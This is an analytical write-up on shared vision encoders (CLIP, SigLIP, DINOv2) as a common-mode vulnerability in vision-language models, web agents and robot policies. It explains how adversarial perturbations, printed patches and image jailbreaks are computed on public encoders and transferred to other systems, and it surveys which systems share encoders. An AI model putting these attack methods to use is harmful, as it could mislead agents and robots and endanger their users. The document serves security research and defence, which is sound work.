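# Shared pretrained vision encoders as a common-mode vulnerability in AI agents

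## Background: shared vision encoders and common-mode failure

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of different parts of the image. Many vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about pictures, begin with a vision encoder. So do many web agents that work from screenshots and many robot policies, which convert camera images into movements. Developers often download a published encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, Google DeepMind's SigLIP or Meta's DINOv2, rather than train their own, and build the rest of the system around it.

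Because many separately built systems reuse the same published encoder, a crafted image, sticker or printed surface that disrupts the encoder might disrupt many of them at once, much as one flaw in a common operating system exposes every office that runs it. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, argue that pretraining of this kind "endows downstream models with shared adversarial vulnerabilities". A downstream model here means any model or agent built on a published encoder.

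### One image through a vision-language model

PaliGemma (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) is a small open VLM from Google. It uses a single linear layer to connect a public SigLIP encoder to Gemma, a language model. The encoder has about 400 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma has 2 billion. When a user submits a photograph, the software resizes it to a fixed square, 224 pixels on a side in the smallest version. The encoder divides the square into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs one feature vector per patch, 256 in all. The encoder's layers mix information across patches, so a disturbance in one corner can alter features everywhere.

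A small network called the projector converts these vectors to the length that the language model requires. In LLaVA, an early open VLM built on CLIP, the projector was a single trainable matrix W. Multiplying CLIP's features Z by W gives vectors H = WZ of the same length as the language model's word vectors (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The language model then receives the 256 image vectors followed by the words of the question, and generates its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time.

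*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the language model's visual input as f_A(f_V(v)), where v is the image, f_V the encoder and f_A the projector. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so if the encoder returns misleading features, the language model has no other copy of the image to check them against. A better language model does not necessarily come with a new encoder. *PaliGemma 2* (2024), with versions of up to 28 billion weights, uses newer language models than the original PaliGemma but a SigLIP encoder of the same size.

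### From image to movement

A robot policy, or vision-language-action model (VLA), adds one stage to the same chain. The policy in *OpenVLA* (2024) has two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, followed by a projector and the 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2. It receives a camera image and an instruction, such as to put an eggplant into a pot. Each encoder turns the image into 256 vectors, one per patch, and the software joins each SigLIP vector to the DINOv2 vector for the same patch. The language model then outputs a string of special tokens that encodes seven numbers specifying the gripper's next movement.

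*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later version that replaces the language model's output layer with a small network, often called an action head, that produces continuous values. This version also accepts several views, such as one from a fixed camera and one from the robot's wrist, but it passes them all through the same pair of encoders. The wrist camera therefore protects more reliably against an obstructed view than against an image that disrupts the encoders.

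Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built *π0* on the whole of PaliGemma and so inherited its vision encoder, SigLIP. The policy encodes two or three camera images, projects them, and combines them with the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. An added 300-million-weight network, called the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of 50 actions. The developers, from Physical Intelligence, write that they chose PaliGemma because it was convenient and small enough for real-time control, and that any pretrained VLM would fit their framework.

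PaliGemma's encoder is a modified SigLIP, however. Developers can freeze an encoder, keeping its published weights, or fine-tune it by training it further. They commonly freeze it in the first stage of joint training, but Beyer and colleagues trained PaliGemma's encoder along with the rest of the model, raising the encoder's learning rate slowly so that early errors from the language model would not damage it. Black and colleagues then trained the model further on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Two systems can therefore have encoders that come from the same original but now have different weights.

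### Training and reuse of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on batches of 32,768 pairs. Training pushed the vectors of each image and its own caption toward similar directions, and pushed the vectors of mismatched images and captions apart.

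SigLIP uses the same kind of data with a simpler objective. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained the model to judge separately whether each possible pairing of picture and caption in a batch belongs together. For an image vector x and a caption vector y, the penalty is log(1 + exp(−z(t x·y + b))), where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are learned parameters.

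Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without captions. They used 142 million curated images to train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and some patches are blanked out for the student only, so the student has to infer the missing content from its surroundings.

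Developers reuse vision encoders partly because training a large one takes a lot of compute. The largest CLIP vision transformer took 12 days on 256 graphics processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours, and Oquab and colleagues reported 22,016 processor-hours for one training run of their largest model. They also froze that encoder and trained a system on top of it to label every pixel of a scene. This took 28 hours on 16 older processors, or about 450 processor-hours, and the system came within three points of the best published score. A small company could still train a modest encoder itself. Zhai and colleagues trained a base-sized SigLIP from scratch in five days on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

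Developers also reuse encoders for quality and convenience. Beyer and colleagues took existing encoder and language-model weights to benefit from training recipes that others had already refined and scaled up. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained the encoders in *SigLIP 2* on up to 2,048 TPU chips and kept the architecture of the first SigLIP so that existing users could "simply swap out" the weights. A developer who has built around one encoder in the family can therefore upgrade within the family more easily than switch to another.

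### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker has optimised to make a model err. At 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph of the dog consists of 150,528 brightness values (three colours per pixel), each between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255, which Hu and colleagues use throughout, lets the attacker move each value by at most eight steps, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A person would notice little or no difference. The altered image is x′ = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, and no entry of δ may exceed 8/255 in size when brightness is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

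To find δ, the attacker runs the image through a model and calculates, for every brightness value at once, which direction of change would do the most harm. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats; Hu and colleagues did this 250 times per image. An attack can also target the encoder alone, rather than the final answer, by maximising feature displacement, the difference between the encoder's output on the altered image and on the clean one. This requires neither the user's question nor the correct reply.

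An adversarial patch changes only one region of the picture, such as the area covered by a sticker on the arm of the sofa, but there is no limit on how much it can change the pixels there. The patch is visible, but an attacker can print it and place it in a real scene, whereas altering every pixel of a robot's camera feed would require access to the feed. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many different images, so the attacker can compute it in advance without knowing which image it will be applied to.

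Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, such as the model describing the dog as a boat or producing nonsense. A targeted attack has to cause a particular output, such as the answer that the sofa is empty or a movement of the robot arm to the left. Far more outputs satisfy an untargeted attack than a targeted one, so causing errors in many models is weak evidence that anyone could control them.

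The attacker computes δ on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, unseen model, the target. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a target that was not used to compute δ. Mei and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the target model the attacker has: all of it (white-box), part of it (grey-box), or only a stand-in (black-box). Published encoders blur these categories because an outsider who cannot inspect a commercial product may still have an exact copy of its first component, the encoder, if the developer kept it frozen and the outsider can identify it.

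### Common-mode failure

Two security cameras watch the same door so that one still records if the other breaks. Suppose each breaks down on one day in a thousand, independently of the other. Both will then be out on one day in a million. If both also depend on a single power supply that fails on one day in ten thousand, the door will go unwatched at least a hundred times as often, even though the cameras themselves are as reliable as before.

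Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia, in its entry *common mode failure* (2014), requires that two or more components fail "in the same manner or mode due to a single event or cause". Its entry *common cause failures* (2015) drops the condition about manner and covers failures of items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another". According to a note in that entry, the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The broader sense is more useful for vision encoders, because a picture that leads one VLM to wrongly report a boat and another to wrongly report a loaf of bread still defeats the safeguard of consulting both.

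A shared encoder differs from a shared power supply in two ways. Each system runs its own copy of the encoder, so a common failure requires an input that reaches many copies, such as a picture on a popular web page or a design on mass-produced packaging. Also, a dead power supply always stops both cameras, whereas a displaced feature vector may or may not change what a downstream model does.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

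The case for a common-mode vulnerability consists of four claims:

1. Agents share encoders.
2. An image that displaces one encoder's features also displaces the features of the encoders descended from it.
3. The downstream models then fail at their tasks.
4. They fail because the encoder is shared, and not because all vision models have similar weaknesses.

Where developers publish component records, these can show that agents share an encoder. "Sharing" can mean using frozen copies, fine-tuned descendants or, more loosely, an old architecture with new weights. The type of sharing affects whether feature displacement spreads between agents. Identical weights applied to identical pixels give identical features, so an image that displaces the features of one frozen copy does the same to another, provided that both systems resize the image in the same way. For a fine-tuned descendant, the effect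 has to be measured.

Displaced features do not guarantee a wrong answer either. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that an encoder gave most weight to different image regions from those LLaVA emphasised while generating its response. An attacker may therefore use the perturbation budget to change features that the language model hardly uses. The effect also depends on the user's question. A perturbation that ruins the features of a dog in the image may not affect the answer if the user asks about the colour of the wall.

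Causation is the hardest of the four to establish, because attacks also transfer between models with different encoders. Mei and colleagues report that perturbations computed on CLIP harm Qwen-VL, a VLM with a different encoder. Hu and colleagues' attack worked on targets whose encoder architecture differed from the surrogate's, although those targets were also built on CLIP models. General similarity among vision models would produce some such transfer even without a shared component.

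*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares question-answering systems that have the same LLaVA language model and projector but different encoders: ordinary CLIP and three versions of CLIP that researchers had trained further to resist attack. Untargeted perturbations of at most 4/255 computed on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on systems with the hardened encoders, while perturbations computed on one hardened encoder transferred better to the other hardened encoders. The choice of encoder clearly affected transfer in this test. But the hardened encoders were all derived from CLIP, so a shared origin was not enough for attacks to transfer. Their general resistance to small perturbations could also explain why the perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP had so little effect.

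*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a wider range of encoders. Within LLaVA, untargeted attacks transferred well among CLIP-based encoders and between two encoders from another family, AdvXL. They transferred poorly between the two families, even though all the systems used the same language model. This is evidence against the idea that all vision models have the same weak points.

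Results from Prismatic, a research suite of open VLMs, are less favourable. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that image jailbreaks (pictures optimised to make a model comply with requests it should refuse) showed little or no transfer to any other model in the suite, even when optimised on eight models together. It also reports little sign that a shared vision component determined whether attacks transferred, but that finding concerns text attacks, for which nobody would expect the image encoder to be decisive. The failed image jailbreaks are more relevant evidence, though they aimed to produce a particular kind of behaviour, which is harder than causing the untargeted errors in the LLaVA tests.

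None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of sharing an encoder from the effect of using similar ones, because encoders in the same family resemble each other in training data, objective and often architecture, as well as in the weights they derive from. A sharper experiment would train two encoders with the same recipe but different random initial weights, build otherwise identical systems on each, and test whether an attack computed on one encoder works better against systems built on that encoder than against systems built on the other.

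## Published components: which agents are built on which encoders

The first of the four claims, that agents share encoders, is the easiest to check. Developers of open models usually name the vision encoder in a technical report or on the model card, the description published with the downloadable weights. They are less consistent about reporting what they did with the encoder afterwards. Two systems that both list SigLIP may use frozen copies of it, fine-tuned versions, or encoders that share only its training recipe, so each of these cases needs its own count.

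### Identical frozen weights

The original LLaVA, from April 2023, attached a language model to a frozen copy of CLIP's ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that divides images into 14-pixel patches. *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, 2025), a survey of more than 70 vision-language models (VLMs), reports that most of them reused this encoder for the next two years while scaling up only the language model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenFlamingo, another open VLM, also uses CLIP's image encoder.

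*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language VLM for cybersecurity that uses a public encoder file, google/siglip-so400m-patch14-384. This is the 400-million-weight version of SigLIP, which takes a 384-pixel square image, divides it into 14-pixel patches, and outputs 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers. The developers trained a new projector and language model but left the encoder frozen by default, partly because this halved the memory that training needed for intermediate results. With the encoder frozen, anyone who downloads the same file can compute the exact features that VectraYX's projector receives.

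Tschannen and colleagues kept the vision encoders frozen when they compared SigLIP 2 with its rivals inside a VLM, and wrote that freezing has "essentially no impact on quality". *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that Google also froze Gemma 3's encoder, a 400-million-weight SigLIP model that takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, while training the language model. Any product based on Gemma 3 therefore has the same encoder weights, unless its developer retrained them.

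Component records are often too vague to confirm that two encoder files match. Even for Gemma 3, Xiao's survey lists SigLIP 2 in the text and SigLIP in the table. The robot policy OE-VLA, described in *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025), uses a SigLIP encoder with the same size, patch width and input resolution as VectraYX's, so both probably started from the same file. OE-VLA uses this one encoder for its fixed camera, its wrist camera and any pictures in the user's instruction, so a crafted picture can reach the encoder through any of them.

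### Weights fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Robot policies often start from a public checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and then change it. OpenVLA started from Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model whose SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders have about 600 million weights together. Earlier work on vision-language models had favoured freezing the encoders, but *OpenVLA* found that fine-tuning them was crucial for robot control. The paper suggests that the published features lacked the fine spatial detail needed for precise movement. Training made 27 passes through 970,000 recorded robot episodes, so the encoders could have drifted considerably from the published ones. OpenVLA uses 224-pixel images because 384-pixel images tripled the training time without improving performance.

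Later policies inherited OpenVLA's two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, or adopted the same pair. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT as a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA. *PokeVLA* (2026) combines pretrained versions of both encoders with a much smaller language model of half a billion weights.

The second encoder gives these policies a partial safeguard. The encoders were trained differently, so a perturbation computed on SigLIP alone may leave much of the DINOv2 half of each feature vector intact. But both encoders are public, and an attacker who knows that a policy uses both can compute one perturbation against the pair.

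Physical Intelligence's first policy, π0 by Black and colleagues, has a longer lineage, from SigLIP through PaliGemma. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes loading π0's vision and language weights into PaliGemma's public 224-pixel checkpoint to get text output. This shows that the two models have the same layout, but training may still have changed π0's weights substantially.

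The company has since changed its base model. OpenTau, an open reimplementation of its policies, builds π0.5 on PaliGemma, like π0, but builds π0.6 (November 2025) on the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. It also raises the input size from 224 to 448 pixels, half the width that Gemma 3's encoder normally takes. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) also built *π0.7* on Gemma 3, including its vision encoder, which they adapted to compress a history of video frames into a fixed number of vectors. The policy can also receive pictures of the intended next state of the scene from a separate image generator based on BAGEL. An attack on π0.7 could therefore work through the generator as well as the policy's own encoder.

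A product's name is a poor guide to its encoder. OpenPIE-0.6, for example, is an independent imitation of π0.6. Its model card says that Physical Intelligence did not release the weights of π0.6. OpenPIE-0.6 uses PaliGemma and 384-pixel images, whereas OpenTau uses Gemma 3 and 448-pixel images. A researcher who tested an attack on OpenPIE-0.6 would learn little about the encoder in π0.6.

Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's open VLM, has probably moved further from its original encoder than any other system here. Its developers started from official SigLIP 2 checkpoints, changed how the encoder represents position so that it could accept images of varying size, and trained it again (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025)). They froze the encoder briefly while they trained the projector, then trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and image data. They also send features from three depths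 of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, as well as the encoder's final output. A perturbation computed only on the final features of the public SigLIP 2 would not account for the changed weights or the additional paths for visual information. The training data included records of agents operating graphical interfaces, so the encoder matters for web agents as well as for chat.

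*PhiZero* (2026), a model that predicts how physical scenes will unfold, inherits Qwen3-VL's encoder because its reasoning component started from the 4-billion-weight version of that model. A reader would have to check two sets of documentation to find that the encoder descends from SigLIP 2.

Knowing the ancestry of two encoders is not enough to tell how similar they still are. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded the visual features of two robot policies on the same images and fitted a linear formula to predict one set from the other. The formula accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation, so the features had much in common but were far from interchangeable.

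### The same recipe with different weights

Encoders can also be trained by the same method without sharing any weights. In the Qwen3-VL family, for example, most models use the 400-million-parameter version of SigLIP 2, but the two smallest use a 300-million-parameter version. A component list would show "SigLIP 2" for both.

Benchmark results lead developers to choose the same family of encoders. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) tested frozen encoders from CLIP, SigLIP and DFN, which follows CLIP's method with different data. SigLIP beat CLIP by four to six points on questions about charts and documents, and the researchers chose it. In a larger comparison, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of SigLIP 2 took the first nine places, with average scores from 53.1 to 55.0. A developer could pick any of several without losing much performance,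 but all of them came from one Google project.

### Separate encoders and models without one

Some developers train their own vision encoders. Xiao marks two systems as having encoders that their developers trained from scratch: Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral, and MiniMax-VL-01. Both appear in a longer list of "custom" encoders, but the label is applied loosely, since the list also includes two GLM models from Zhipu AI that share a published encoder, AIMv2. The InternVL models also have a separate line of encoders. InternVL3-14B uses the InternViT encoder, which its developers adapted by training it jointly with the language model.

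Alibaba has recently adopted a widely shared encoder, while Google has moved away from one. Xiao lists custom encoders for Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, so Alibaba's change came with Qwen3-VL. Google used SigLIP in PaliGemma and Gemma 3, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes new frozen encoders, with 150 million weights for the two smallest models and 550 million for the two largest. rnagabh, a Hugging Face user who extracted the larger encoder, found that it has a different internal structure from Gemma 3's and supports images of varying shape. It is therefore not a plain copy of the earlier encoder, although Google could have reused the earlier encoder's training methods or data.

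The 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder. It cuts the image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and converts each into a language-model vector with a single matrix of 35 million weights. The language model must learn the rest of the visual processing. An attacker therefore cannot target the model through a public encoder that other systems also contain, but this does not make it resistant to crafted images.

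### Fifteen systems compared

The table groups systems by the origin of their encoders. For several robot policies, it lists the checkpoint that training started from, because that is better documented than how much the encoder's weights changed afterwards.

| Origin of encoder | System | Date | Encoder and input size | Second encoder | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, through PaliGemma | PaliGemma | July 2024 | SigLIP So400m/14, 224 pixels in the smallest version | None | Fine-tuned |
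| | π0 | October 2024 | PaliGemma's SigLIP, 224 | None | Started from PaliGemma |
| | π0.5 (as in OpenTau) | 2025 | PaliGemma's SigLIP, 224 | None | Started from PaliGemma |
| SigLIP, through Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 | March 2025 | SigLIP, 400 million weights, 896 | None | Frozen |
| | π0.6 (as in OpenTau) | November 2025 | Gemma 3's SigLIP, 448 | None | Started from Gemma 3 |
| | π0.7 | April 2026 | Gemma 3's SigLIP, adapted for video | None in the policy; separate image generator | Started from Gemma 3 |
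| SigLIP and DINOv2 together | OpenVLA | June 2024 | SigLIP, 224 | DINOv2 | Fine-tuned |
| | OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | OpenVLA's SigLIP | DINOv2 | Started from OpenVLA |
| | PokeVLA | April 2026 | SigLIP | DINOv2 | Started from pretrained encoders |
| CLIP | LLaVA | April 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 | None | Frozen |
| SigLIP 2 | Qwen3-VL | November 2025 | SigLIP 2 So400m (Large in the 2B and 4B models), variable size | None | Fine-tuned |
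| InternViT | InternVL3-14B | 2025 | InternViT-300M-448px-V2_5, 448 | None | Fine-tuned |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | October 2024 | Own encoder, 400 million weights | None | Trained from scratch |
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 550 million weights, variable size | None | Frozen |
| No encoder | Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | Patches of 48 by 48 pixels | None | Not applicable |

### The effective number of encoders

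Unlike a simple count, the effective number of encoders gives a rare encoder less weight than a dominant one. It is 1 divided by the sum of all s_i², where s_i is the share of systems that have encoder i. Five encoders with equal shares give an effective number of five. If one encoder has 80 per cent and the other four have 5 per cent each, the sum is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65, and the effective number falls to about 1.5.

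Fourteen of the systems in the table have an encoder. If each origin counts as a separate encoder, three origins have three systems each and five have one each. The sum of squared shares is (3 × 9 + 5 × 1)/196 = 32/196, so the effective number is about 6.1. The answer changes a great deal with the definition of sharing:

| What counts as the same encoder | Group sizes | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
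| Only identical weights, if every system's copy differs | Fourteen groups of 1 | 14 |
| The same origin in the table | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.1 |
| Any version of the first SigLIP | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 |
| Any version of SigLIP or SigLIP 2 | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 |

The effective number near two comes from the loosest definitions, under which an attack is least certain to carry over. Under the strictest definition, these fourteen have no overlap, although frozen copies exist elsewhere, for example in VectraYX. The calculation also counts SigLIP as the only encoder in OpenVLA and its relatives. Dividing each of them equally between SigLIP and DINOv2 raises the effective number from 2.3 to 3.1.

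The effective number also depends on which systems are counted. Four of the fourteen are successive models from Physical Intelligence, and counting only the latest, π0.7, raises the effective number from 2.3 to 3.0. A broader sample is less concentrated. Among the 55 systems that Xiao lists outside the multi-encoder and encoder-free groups, 17 use encoders from the SigLIP family, 12 from OpenAI's CLIP family, 6 from InternViT and 4 from EVA-CLIP. If the remaining 16 all used different encoders, the effective number would be about 6.0. That is an upper limit, because some of those 16 share encoders.

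The same list suggests that the dominant encoder has changed. Of the 19 systems from 2025 in this sample, eight use SigLIP encoders and none uses one from the CLIP family. An attack that works on every CLIP-based model would miss most new releases.

### Deployments and closed models

The totals above count models rather than deployments, so a research policy that runs on two laboratory robots adds as much as a VLM inside a popular phone app. If a single system accounted for 80 per cent of all installations, the effective number could not exceed 1/0.8², or about 1.6, however varied the rest were. Xiao writes that the CLIP encoders of the early VLMs "still dominate production systems today", but gives no citation or usage figures. Companies may well keep older models in service, but a list of published models cannot confirm the claim. Measuring exposure would require knowing how many copies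 of each system are running and which encoder version each copy uses.

Closed commercial models are even harder to match to encoders, because the leading developers do not publish component records comparable to those of open models. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are missing from Xiao's table. A ranking of chat models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first but leaves its architecture type and number of weights blank, though it gives both for every open model. An outsider generally cannot establish whether such a system has a separate vision encoder, whether that encoder descends from a public checkpoint, whether the developer froze it, or how the software resizes images before they reach it.

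The same gap affects robotics. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes existing robot policies as mostly closed, with little information about their architecture or training. A product with no published component record may still contain a public encoder, because companies can build closed products on open models. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence, for example, permits commercial use.

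## Theory: when a perturbation of one encoder carries over to other models

Suppose several developers build models on the same frozen vision encoder, E. Their models compute g₁(E(x)), g₂(E(x)) and so on, where x is the image and each g is everything after the encoder (the projector, the language model and, in some robot policies, an action head). If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the encoder's output changes by exactly E(x + δ) − E(x) in every model, and the models can differ only in how their later layers respond.

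Hu and colleagues rely on this kind of inheritance when they attack the encoder's intermediate features. An attack on a model's final answer would depend on how its task measures error, so it might not carry over to a model with a different task.

The argument requires identical pixels at the encoder's input, and preprocessing can make them differ. If one system halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, a checkerboard perturbation of +8 and −8 brightness steps averages to zero and disappears. A system that keeps the full resolution receives the whole perturbation. The displacement also depends on the image. Two robots that pass the same poster at different angles receive different pixels, so the attacker needs a pattern that works across many views.

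### How an encoder can give unrelated models a common weakness

An encoder can make two models sensitive to the same pixels even if the models use its features in unrelated ways. For example, an encoder might have only two output features. The first changes by 10 for each unit of some pixel pattern, and the second changes by 1 for each unit of another. Model A adds the two features, and model B subtracts the second from the first.

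A depends on the feature direction (1, 1) and B on (1, −1), which are at right angles. But the encoder amplifies one pixel pattern much more than the other, so the models' sensitivities to pixels are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point almost the same way. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. The most efficient attack on A is therefore close to the most efficient attack on B.

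A third model, C, subtracts the first feature from the second, so its sensitivity is (−10, 1). The perturbation that raises A's output lowers C's by nearly as much. An untargeted attack might succeed on both, since a large change in either direction can cause an error. A targeted attack that needs both outputs to rise would fail on C, even though the shared encoder changes both models' features identically.

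### Fine-tuned encoders and the linear-alignment bound

Once a developer fine-tunes the encoder, its features no longer move exactly as the published encoder's do. Lu and colleagues handle this case by assuming that the target's features are approximately a linear function of the surrogate's:

f_target(x) = f_surrogate(x) A + e(x)

Here A is a fixed matrix called the alignment map, and e(x) is the residual, the part of the target's features that A does not predict. The formula uses features from after the projector, so A has to account for differences between the projectors as well as the encoders. Lu and colleagues also assume that adding the patch to an image changes the residual by a vector of length at most ε.

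Write Δz for the surrogate's feature displacement, Δg for the target's, and Δe for the change in the residual. Subtracting the formula for the clean image from the formula for the patched one gives

Δg = Δz A + Δe

A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different directions. Its smallest singular value, σ_min, is the factor for the direction that it stretches least or shrinks most. The length of Δz A is therefore at least σ_min times the length of Δz. In the worst case Δe points the opposite way and cancels up to ε of that length, so

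‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min ‖Δz‖ − ε

where the double bars denote length. If the two models have identical encoders and projectors, A changes nothing, σ_min is 1 and ε is 0, which agrees with the frozen case.

Suppose instead that σ_min is 0.5, the patch moves the surrogate's features by 10, and ε is 2. The target's features must then move by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If σ_min is 0.01, the bound falls to 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, which guarantees nothing because a distance can't be negative. The bound then guarantees movement in the target only if the surrogate's features move by more than 200, compared with more than 4 when σ_min is 0.5.

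Part of the attack maximises a different measure, the sum of the absolute changes in all the features. For this measure, Lu and colleagues derive a weaker bound that divides σ_min by √d, where d is the number of features in a vector. With 4,096 features, √d is 64. In the example with σ_min = 0.5, if a displacement of 10 falls entirely on one feature, the weaker bound guarantees nothing, while the bound based on length guarantees 3.

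### What the bound leaves open

The evidence for linear alignment consists of two measurements. The linear fit described earlier had an R² (the share of the variation it explains) of about 0.654. Lu and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of directions, one in each model's feature space, along which the features are most strongly correlated. The leading pairs had correlations close to 1, the maximum.

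These measurements cannot establish that σ_min is large. Suppose the surrogate outputs two features, (a, b), and the target outputs (a, 0). A linear formula predicts the target perfectly, so R² and the leading canonical correlation are both 1. But σ_min is 0, because a perturbation that changes only b has no effect on the target. The bound depends on the worst-matched direction, while R² measures how well the formula predicts overall and the leading correlations describe the best-matched directions. Correlation also ignores scale, so two features can be perfectly correlated even if one changes only a hundredth as much as the other.

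A moderately good fit also doesn't show that ε is small. About a third of the variation remains unexplained, and the linear formula may fit patched images less well than ordinary camera images. Lu and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where σ_min is "not small" and the residual is modest. Applying the finished patch to both models and comparing how far each one's features move would be a direct measurement, and more convincing than either R² or the correlations.

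The attacker's optimisation may also favour directions that the target does not share, because it rewards any movement in the surrogate. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a CLIP transformer as the surrogate. They computed perturbations on images with almost no content, such as random noise or the average of a whole dataset, and then added them to real photographs. The perturbations were much less effective on ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models of a different design, than on the surrogate. The drop was smaller on a related CLIP model. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of an attack reflects quirks of the surrogate rather than the content of the image.

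Fine-tuned models can nonetheless stay very close to their starting point. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes a test on 13 saved versions of one Llama 3 language model, fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps. The average cosine similarity between the internal features of any two versions exceeded 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed language models. Attacks using learned input vectors transferred consistently among these versions, although they had almost always failed to transfer between independent models.

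This test supports the idea that light fine-tuning preserves vulnerabilities, but it used language models rather than vision encoders. OpenVLA's 27 passes through its robot data, or Qwen3-VL's training on trillions of tokens, could change an encoder far more. Similarity scores can also be misleading. In the same test, some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 on another common measure, centred kernel alignment, which is about the same as pairs related by fine-tuning.

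### From displaced features to a wrong answer

*Grounding-Driven Attack* sets two conditions for transfer: the perturbation must change the target's encoder output, and that change must alter what the complete model produces. A shared frozen encoder guarantees only the first condition, and the linear-alignment bound likewise covers only changes in features.

To see how much the second condition matters, the researchers compared the 20 per cent of image patches most important to a CLIP encoder with the 20 per cent most important to LLaVA, which is built on CLIP. The overlap, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.112. Two random sets would score about 0.111, since 4 per cent of patches would fall in both and 36 per cent in at least one. Knowing which patches mattered most to the encoder therefore did not help predict which mattered most to LLaVA.

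Patches related to the words of a caption overlapped with LLaVA's about twice as much, at 0.223. An existing encoder attack had disturbed only 41 per cent of the most caption-relevant patches. Concentrating the perturbation on such regions raised the share of LLaVA captions that it spoiled, as judged by another model, from 46 to 55 per cent.

The projector may be another obstacle. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, no two of the VLMs compared had similar projector outputs for the same 100 small photographs. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and optimised noise directly on the language model's visual input, the resulting jailbreaks did transfer. They infer that the projectors had prevented ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring. A real attacker can change only the pixels, so this experiment shows where transfer might fail but does not provide a practical way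 to achieve it.

Lu and colleagues suggest that path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for a disturbed decision on a physical robot. A brief shift in the encoder's features may then change one command without making the task fail.

### Similar features without shared weights

On a rival account, attacks would transfer even if nobody reused an encoder. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict what an image shows but that tiny changes can reverse. For example, most photographs of dogs might contain a faint texture that people don't notice. Networks trained separately on similar data would learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses those features would mislead all of those networks.

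A perturbation can transfer between two networks even if their internal features differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes a simple case where two networks give the same output for every image but have different internal features, as if one network's feature vectors were a rotated copy of the other's. Any change to the pixels must harm both equally, because their outputs always agree.

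Adding the same displacement directly to both networks' features gives a very different result. If the rotation is random, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the harm to the first, where H is the number of features, and the effect is as likely to help as to hurt. For SigLIP's vectors of 1,152 numbers, that is only about 2.4 per cent. Comparing feature vectors number by number can therefore make two networks look unrelated even though they fail on the same images.

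The same researchers trained ten small image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They then optimised pixel perturbations to make images of one class look like another chosen class. These worked about as well or slightly less well on classifiers they had not used in the optimisation, which is good evidence that transfer does not require shared weights. The perturbations were large, though. If they were measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit on their size was about eight times the usual 8/255.

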